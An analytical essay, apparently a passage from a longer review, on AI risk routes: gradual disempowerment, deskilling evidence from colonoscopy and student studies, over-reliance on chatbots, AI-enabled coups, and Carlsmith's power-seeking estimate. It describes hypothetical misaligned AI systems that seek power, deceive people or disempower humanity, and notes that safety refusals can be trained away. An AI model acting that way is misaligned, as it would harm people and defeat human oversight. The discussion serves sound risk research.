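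Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has stayed one. This suggests that people don't automatically lose influence when the state depends less on them. But Norway still needs its people to work and pay tax, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state no longer needed them.

Tom Davidson replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper. His main economic point is that people would still own the machines. Suppose an economy earns 100 a year, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. If the owners' machines did all the work, the whole 100 would go to the owners. Humans as a group would lose nothing, but anyone who had lived on wages would have no income unless the state taxed the owners to provide one. Davidson concludes that extreme concentration of power among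 a few people is more likely than everyone losing power. He guesses that everyone losing power even though developers have solved alignment is ten times less likely than either that concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

He argues similarly that even if AI produced most culture, people with money would still decide what to buy. On politics, he can't see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and companies would let themselves be pushed aside if truthful AI advisers were warning them.

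Kulveit answered that formal ownership may not bring control. For example, the British tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, though the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. He also argued that culture shapes what consumers want, so buying power is a poor defence against whoever produces the culture. He expects that government AI systems would serve the institution more than the person nominally in charge of it.

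The royal example supports both sides. A title can outlast the power that went with it, but English kings did not lose their power unnoticed. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him. On the present evidence, Davidson seems right that concentration of power is easier to explain than the disempowerment of everybody, including the powerful. Most people would lose their influence in either case.

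A different criticism is that these scenarios leave out politics. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the decline but neglect feedback that would slow it, so in their account society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People respond to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done, and he thinks both these reactions and the technology itself may cause some of the most serious disruption. This is a reasonable correction to any forecast of a smooth decline, but opposition needs leverage. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. Resistance would therefore have a better chance early, while people's work still mattered.

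### Doctors after using AI

The evidence on skill is more direct, though it covers months rather than generations. The most widely reported study is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The software was switched on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

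Before the doctors had the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards the figure was 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later patients were slightly younger and included more men, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

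The comparison was before and after, not randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani urged caution about blaming AI alone. The review *Augmentation or erosion* lists a general trend over time, a different mix of patients and seasonal variation as possible explanations. It found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill this way.

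Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible, according to Fortune (2025). Over-reliance would fit the speed of the change. Doctors are unlikely to forget in three months what they learned over decades, but they might search less carefully once they are used to software that points things out. A lapse of attention would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

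A longer and larger study found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

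| Doctors | Before AI | While using AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish study, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | Not in this comparison | 22.4% |
| Norwegian study, 6 experienced (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian study, 7 inexperienced (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their rate stayed somewhat higher after they stopped using it, but their later patients were older and more often had symptoms, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for such factors. So the doctors neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the software.

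The study can't rule out a modest decline. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, and some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. Still, the study followed each doctor for longer than the Polish study did and took the software away completely. Together, the two studies leave it uncertain whether this kind of AI makes trained doctors worse. Neither can show what would happen to doctors who had trained with AI from the start, who are the main concern of Russell's argument.

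### Students and programmers learning with AI

Experiments on learners address the worry about passing on knowledge more directly. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. They randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with only their books and notes, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a tutoring version that gave hints prepared with teachers and withheld the answers. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

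During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% better than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% better. In the exam, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% worse than pupils who had practised without AI, while the tutor group did about as well as them. Many pupils with the ordinary chatbot had simply asked it for answers. They did not realise they had learned less.

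The random assignment makes it likely that the chatbot caused the difference. But the experiment had only four practice sessions, so it can't show whether the pupils would have caught up or changed how they used the chatbot. The experiment is also relevant to Russell's idea that people will choose a slightly too helpful machine. Developers can build a tutor that avoids most of the harm, but a pupil with homework due tomorrow may well prefer the version that gives the answer.

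Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic found something similar among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They had 52 programmers, mostly early in their careers, complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz soon afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a person would need to check an AI system's code. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, and that difference could have been due to chance.

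Scores also varied with how the programmers used the assistant. Those who left the coding to the AI tended to score below 40%, while those who asked it for explanations or checked their understanding tended to score 65% or more. The programmers chose their own approach, so the more motivated ones may have both asked better questions and learned more. The study shows that delegating can get in the way of learning something new, but it covered only 52 people in one short session, so it can't show how a programmer's ability changes over a career.

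Russell's argument depends most on how much knowledge each generation fails to pass on once people no longer need it. If each generation passed on 95% of its knowledge, about 60% would remain after ten generations, but nothing would be lost if schools and books made up the difference each time. No experiment has measured this loss, and an experiment lasting a few months could not do so.

### How often people hand over judgement

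A person can lose influence over her own life without losing any skill, if she lets an AI system decide for her. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for this in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Two of the four researchers had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team used AI to identify conversations that could distort what a user believes, values or does. For example, a user might ask Claude whether her partner is abusive and accept its verdict, or send a personal message exactly as Claude wrote it.

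Severe cases were rare. The researchers found serious potential to distort beliefs in about 1 conversation in 1,300, value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and actions in 1 in 6,000. Milder cases occurred in roughly 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. At these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 with serious potential to distort value judgements. The rates rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers couldn't say why.

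The classifications measure potential for harm, and the study could rarely confirm that a user was harmed. It also covers only one company's chatbot, and that company helped conduct the study. The most worrying finding for Russell's argument is that users rated conversations with this potential more favourably than others. Training a model on those ratings alone could reward it for taking over people's judgement.

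People rely on AI much more heavily in experiments where they solve puzzles. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave people reasoning questions with tempting wrong answers and let them consult a chatbot, secretly controlling whether it was right. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without AI when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Many had evidently accepted wrong answers to questions they could have answered correctly on their own.

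But it is often sensible to follow an adviser who is usually right, and the experiment's chatbot was deliberately wrong far more often than a good one would be on such questions. The experiment is good evidence that people often don't check an AI system's answers when little is at stake, but they may take more care with bigger decisions, such as whether to take out a mortgage or get married.

### Older tools

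People have long worried about losing skills. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warned that writing would weaken memory. It may have, but it also let people keep far more knowledge than anyone could remember. Calculators are a more recent case. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart reviewed 79 studies in 1986 and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills, except in the fourth grade.

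This is good evidence that a tool needn't damage the skill it assists, provided people keep teaching the skill, and it matches the result for Bastani's tutoring version. The analogy is weaker for AI that replaces skills altogether. A calculator does arithmetic, but its user still has to decide what to calculate and whether the answer makes sense. People displaced by earlier machines could also move to work that machines couldn't do, and had to learn new skills for it. General-purpose AI could, by definition, do the new work too, and could also advise people on what to learn and whether to bother.

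That difference depends on how capable and widely used AI becomes. For tools that leave most of the thinking to people, history is a better guide than Forster's story.

### A preference for ease

Some people would choose a life of ease knowing what they would lose, and it's hard to say they would be wrong. But they would also be choosing for their children, who would grow up with the machines and might never want abilities they had never seen anyone use. Russell counts such changes in preferences among the unsolved problems of his approach, since a machine could satisfy the children's preferences perfectly by giving them a life that would have appalled their grandparents.

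A society can also lose essential skills without anyone wanting it to. One person who forgets how to grow food is in no danger while others remember, but if everyone reasons this way, the knowledge can disappear. To prevent this, a society could pay enough people to keep skills such as farming and electrical engineering in use, much as it already pays for an army in case of war. Everyone else could do as they like.

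### Noticing the decline and reversing it

Aviation shows how an industry can keep people skilled at a task that machines now mostly do. Autopilots fly airliners for most of each flight. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew pulled the aircraft into a stall and did not recover, killing all 228 people on board. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. That year it also adopted a rule requiring airline pilots to practise manual flying in simulators, including slow flight and flight with unreliable speed readings.

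Practice has to cover the right skills. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well even though they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking involved, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising instrument failures. The ability to check and understand a system may fade sooner than the ability to operate it, which is a bad sign for plans that rely on people to supervise AI.

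Aviation also had unusual advantages. Investigators could trace accidents to particular failures, a regulator could force every airline to pay for training, and the pilots were still in the cockpit. A slow decline in people's ability to run an economy might cause no single accident that anyone could investigate. Even over a few weeks, the Turkish pupils didn't notice that they had learned less, and it took an exam to reveal it.

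Lost knowledge can sometimes be recovered. By the time the United States wanted to refurbish some of its nuclear warheads in the 2000s, it had lost the ability to make a material codenamed Fogbank. It had kept few records, and most of the people who knew the process had retired or left. Engineers worked out the process again, but this took at least a year longer than planned and cost tens of millions of dollars. They succeeded because the country still had many other skilled engineers and a government that badly wanted the result.

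Davidson relies on this kind of response when he argues that people can deal with gradual disempowerment as it emerges, with help from AI and a better understanding of the problem than anyone has now. That is a good argument for saving some of the effort for later if the process takes decades, but *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* points out that "gradual" may mean only a few years.

Lost influence is also harder to recover than lost skill. People who have forgotten how to fly a plane or do algebra can take lessons, as long as somebody can still teach them. If people lost their influence over governments and companies, they would have to persuade those institutions to give it back, even though the institutions would no longer depend on their work, taxes or consent.

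## Whether misalignment is the central route

People who call misalignment the central danger from AI may be making any of three claims. The first is that misalignment is the most likely route to catastrophe. The second is that it is a common cause, so that races between companies, races between states and enfeeblement are dangerous largely because the machines involved have the wrong objectives. The third is that fixing misalignment would remove most of the danger. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For instance, misalignment could be the most likely route even if fixing it made other routes more dangerous.

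### If every machine obeyed its owner

One test for all three claims is whether the catastrophe could still happen if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, with no Midas errors and no goals absorbed in training. "Owner" here means whoever controls the system, whether a company, an army or a person with a laptop. The answers change if the systems instead serve everyone their actions affect, so the table covers both cases.

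| Route | Could it still happen if systems obeyed their owners? | If systems served everyone affected? |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue system | No | No |
| Competing companies | Yes, but less easily | Unlikely |
| Rival states | Yes | Unlikely |
| Enfeeblement | Yes | Depends on whether long-term interests count |
| Biological or cyber attack | Yes, perhaps more easily | Unlikely |
| Seizure of power by a small group | Yes, probably more easily | Unlikely |

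If AI systems did as they were told, competition between companies would be much safer, because many of the precautions that a fast firm skips in the two-firm game are checks for obedience. A firm with an obedient system could still harm outsiders for profit.

Obedient weapons would not start a war against their commanders' wishes, but the commanders could still start one, and might do so more readily if they trusted the weapons completely. People could also become enfeebled, as in Forster's story, even if their machines always obeyed them.

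Obedience contributes to the risk of deliberate misuse. A chatbot that refuses to help design a virus or write a program to shut down a power grid is disobeying its user. An attacker who owned a fully obedient system would get the design or the program.

A small group that wants to seize power would gain even more from AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow planned to storm the Russian parliament. Obedient machines would have carried out the assault, but the elite troops the plotters were counting on refused, and the coup collapsed.

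Yann LeCun worries about a milder kind of concentration. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI will control most of the information people see.

### Whose wishes count

If misalignment means a conflict with what the people affected care about, nearly every route in the table involves it. A system that helps a general overthrow a government does what he wants, but not what most of the country wants. Since Russell wants AI to serve all humanity, he can fairly call misalignment the common cause.

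But on this reading the claim is close to true by definition. Any catastrophe is bad for the people affected, so a system that helped to cause it can't have been serving them. The reading also makes the problem much harder to solve. Engineers might find a way to make a machine obey its owner, but a machine that serves everybody has to weigh the interests of people who disagree, which Russell counts as an unsolved problem. Somebody would also have to make companies and armies use it, since no general would choose a weapon that gave the enemy's interests equal weight. The table's last column therefore describes a world where people have already dealt with much of the danger through politics.

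If alignment means only obedience to the owner, the claim is substantive, but it is less clear that fixing misalignment would remove most of the danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe over some period is 6% from disobedient systems, 2% from misuse and 2% from a seizure of power, or about 10% in total. Perfect obedience would remove the 6%, but if it also doubled the other two risks, the total would fall only to 8%. If the starting figures were 2%, 4% and 4%, the total would rise to 16%. Nobody knows the real figures, or whether obedience would double the other risks or hardly change them.

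### Harm without a single culprit

Russell helped to write one of the fuller statements of the view that misalignment of a single system is too narrow a worry. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort the ways AI could harm a whole society by asking about the people who made it:

1. Is one group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility.
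2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact? If not, the impact was bigger than expected, as when something leaks from a lab.
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? If not, it was worse than expected.
4. Did they intend harm? If not, they were wilfully indifferent, perhaps because the product was making money.
5. Were they acting for a state? If so, this is state weaponisation, and if not, criminal weaponisation.

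The scheme covers every case because each question has only two answers. Critch and Russell admit that this alone doesn't make it useful, since one could also sort harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month. It is useful because it shows how much lies outside Russell's usual examples. The machine that fixed the oceans but used up the oxygen would fall under "worse than expected", one of six outcomes.

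Their main example of diffuse responsibility is a story called "The Production Web". Competing firms sell software that helps managers, and it works so well that managers let it run their departments. Companies that keep people in charge are slower and more expensive, and they fail. The automated companies in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing come to trade mostly with each other, until they can keep going without any human input. At first people are richer than ever. By the time people realise that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on those companies for food and power, and the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

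Obedience might not prevent this. Each board could order its own company to slow down, but that company would lose to its rivals, so the boards would have to act together. But the story also relies on ordinary misalignment. The companies' software learned its objectives by copying business leaders, and nobody can read those objectives in its parameters. If the boards could tell the software to protect the water supply and be sure that it would, they could reach and enforce an agreement much more easily.

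Critch and Russell give no evidence that such a web could form. The closest real event they mention is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs from many companies together knocked more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. No single program had to be faulty for this to happen. But people stepped in and reversed the damage, which the people in the story could not do.

In his 2019 book, Russell used one human and one machine as a model of humanity and all its machines. *TASRA* concedes that this "is not enough", because safety also depends on interactions among many systems and many people. On this view, misalignment could still be a common cause, but one could not find the danger by inspecting machines one at a time.

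Other classifications also treat misalignment as one of several dangers. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that *TASRA* doesn't distinguish catastrophes by whether humans take part, or by how many do. The distinction matters because a catastrophe that needs thousands of willing participants gives people chances to stop it that they might not have with a rogue system.

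*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, lists four sources of danger:

- malicious use, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen;
- an AI race, in which competition pushes companies and armies to use unsafe systems or hand over control;
- organisational failures, such as leaks, thefts and ignored warnings;
- rogue AI, which covers systems that exploit flawed objectives, drift from their goals, seek power or deceive people.

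Only the last of the four is misalignment in the narrow sense, but that count is weak evidence of how much misalignment matters, because one accident can have several causes. A race may lead a company to release a system it hasn't tested, and the system may then do harm because it is misaligned. Fixing either problem could prevent the accident.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of experts under Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control), and systemic risks such as the effects on jobs and human autonomy. It doesn't treat misalignment as the root of malicious use or systemic risks. It also judged that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control, though it came out in February, before the attack on Hugging Face.

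### Danger from power itself

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues more directly in *ASI existential risk* that it is a mistake to treat as fundamental the question of whether superintelligent machines will go rogue. Such machines would greatly increase the power to act, including the power to destroy, and he thinks that power is dangerous whether people or machines hold it.

Nielsen builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that there may be a technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of ending civilisation. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin", and nobody knows of one yet. His candidates include an engineered virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola, and mirror bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones, so that immune systems might fail to recognise them. Scientists who had been working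 towards mirror life have publicly given it up for this reason.

Such a recipe would be dangerous mainly because of how many people could use it. If n people were able to release a virus, and each had an independent probability q of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in a million, the yearly risk is 0.01% with 100 people and about 9.5% with 100,000. An AI that lets amateurs do the work of specialists raises this risk by increasing n.

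Some people do want mass death. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits, including trained scientists, and its leaders were trying to bring about an apocalypse. Nielsen cites a historian's estimate that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed only dozens despite its money, scientists and sarin, which can be read as reassuring. But the anthrax it sprayed in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain, and a good adviser would catch that sort of mistake.

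Nielsen thinks that if developers train their systems to refuse dangerous requests, the refusals won't last, because armies will want systems without them and others can train them away. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made a freely available model much more helpful with pandemic agents. A better reply to Nielsen's argument is that society will control laboratory equipment, screen DNA orders and use AI for defence. He takes this reply more seriously and grants that the approach has handled most new technologies. He doubts whether institutions can keep up if AI speeds up science as much as he expects, and he doesn't estimate how fast that would be.

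Nielsen argues that alignment research may be making things worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers developed partly for safety, made ChatGPT polite enough to be a very popular product, and its success drew money into the race to build more powerful systems. He believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he hopes he is wrong.

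This is plausible as history but weaker as advice. If obedient models sell, companies have a reason to develop them with or without safety researchers, so a researcher who stayed away might change very little. Nielsen suggests working on governance and defences outside the AI companies, though he admits he doesn't see a full plan. Much of that work would itself need AI systems that follow instructions.

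### Reasons to keep misalignment at the centre

That dependence is one of the better arguments for Russell's emphasis. A government that uses AI to screen DNA orders, repair software or check that a rival is keeping a treaty has to trust the AI's reports. If the systems are misaligned, they may weaken every other defence at once. Alignment is therefore a precondition for dealing with the other dangers, which is a reason to work on it early. Solving it would not necessarily remove most of the danger, since a dictator could also use a perfectly trustworthy system.

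Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that misaligned agents that wanted power would actively work against the people trying to stop them, unlike contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. This separates misalignment from most accidents, and perhaps from a single terrorist attack, after which survivors can rebuild. It doesn't separate misalignment from a coup, because the people behind a coup also resist, and with obedient machines they could do so very effectively.

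Hardly anyone wants to kill everybody. Even a dictator who no longer needed his subjects would presumably want some people to survive, including himself, whereas a misaligned machine might have no such preference. This strengthens the case that misalignment is the main route from AI to extinction, although an engineered pathogen is the most obvious alternative. The case is weaker if catastrophe also includes permanent tyranny, as it does on the usual definition of existential catastrophe.

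### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith also tried to estimate the risk from misaligned systems. He broke the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The systems he has in mind make plans, understand what power over people would allow them to do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy.

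| Claim | Probability, given the earlier claims | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
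| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded this to about 5% and called it highly unstable. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Changing only two of the estimates is enough to produce a rise of that size. If the two figures of 40% became 60%, the product would be 11.6%.

Multiplying probabilities is correct as long as each one really does assume that the earlier claims are true. In practice people find this hard. Suppose alignment is equally likely to turn out hard or easy. If it is hard, the third, fourth and fifth claims each have a 90% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Someone who considers them separately will put each at 50% and get 12.5% for all three. The right answer is

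½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 36.5%.

The mistake is to forget that if the third claim is true, alignment is probably hard, so the next two claims are more likely too. Carlsmith knew of such problems and added an appendix on them.

The number of steps also affects the estimate. Six claims at 80% each multiply to 26%, so an author can make almost any conclusion look unlikely by splitting the argument into enough steps and being slightly cautious about each. A detailed story can have the opposite effect, persuading people to rate every step too highly.

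The claims may also be stricter than the danger requires. The third is that aligned systems are *much* harder to build than misaligned ones. If they were only a little harder, a hurried company might still release a misaligned one, but the calculation would count that case as safe. So the calculation could underestimate the risk from misalignment even if it were done perfectly.

Carlsmith estimated the risk from only one route, which is the biggest limitation for judging whether misalignment is central. He says there are many other things to worry about with AI, including other existential catastrophes. Without similar estimates for misuse or a seizure of power, his estimate of 5% or 10% can't show which route is most likely.

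### What researchers answer

Surveys of researchers mostly ask about the overall risk from AI, not the part due to misalignment. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers, and 1,321 of them answered a question about the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question didn't specify a date or a cause. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The answers varied too widely for the median to represent a consensus. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%.

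AI Impacts gave other respondents a version of the question that named a cause, human inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. A catastrophe from one cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause, so the higher median probably reflects the wording. Naming loss of control may have made a catastrophe easier to imagine. This version came closest to isolating misalignment, but the result mainly shows how unreliable the survey's answers are.

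A later survey of researchers, from December 2024, gave higher figures. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that the median estimate of the risk of extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%, with a quarter of researchers putting it at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that the typical researcher sees something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". If he had these survey questions in mind, he overstated the result, because they also cover disempowerment, which people could survive.

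The choice of respondents matters at least as much as the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked a similar question of people attending an event at Harvard, and their median answer was in the 40–60% range even before the event began. They had chosen to attend, so their answers are weak evidence of what other people think. AI researchers are a better sample, but being good at training models doesn't make someone good at forecasting extinction. Kauk notes that in a separate forecasting tournament, the estimates of subject experts and of people with strong general forecasting records differed roughly tenfold.

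Asking about extinction at all may influence the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises AI Impacts for framing its questions in a way that promotes the idea of existential threat. Researchers who describe their concerns in their own words seem to worry more about other things. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the person who coded thousands of such answers by hand found the concerns more varied and more immediate than talk of extinction suggests. That doesn't show that researchers think extinction is unlikely, though, because people can worry more about one risk without dismissing another.

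One recent poll does separate misalignment from other causes. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers to name the greatest risk from AI over the next ten years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 37.9% chose misuse by people, 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentration of power and economic disruption, and 20.4% chose misalignment. With so small a sample, each figure could be off by eight or nine points even if the sample were random. Although only about a fifth chose misalignment, nearly two-thirds thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

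Kauk got very different answers by putting the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and having each choose the most likely cause from Hendrycks's four. The answer was rogue AI in 88% of cases, an AI race in 10%, and malicious use in almost none. The models were trained on a great deal of human writing about AI and extinction, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. So their answers aren't expert opinions, and probably reflect how much of that writing is about loss of control.

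The two results are also compatible. Cybernews asked about the greatest risk of the next decade, whereas Kauk asked what would most likely cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Misuse could cause most of the harm in the near future while misalignment causes most of the worst outcomes. Finding out whether researchers believe this would require asking a large sample of them to divide their estimates of existential risk among its causes, which no major survey appears to have done.
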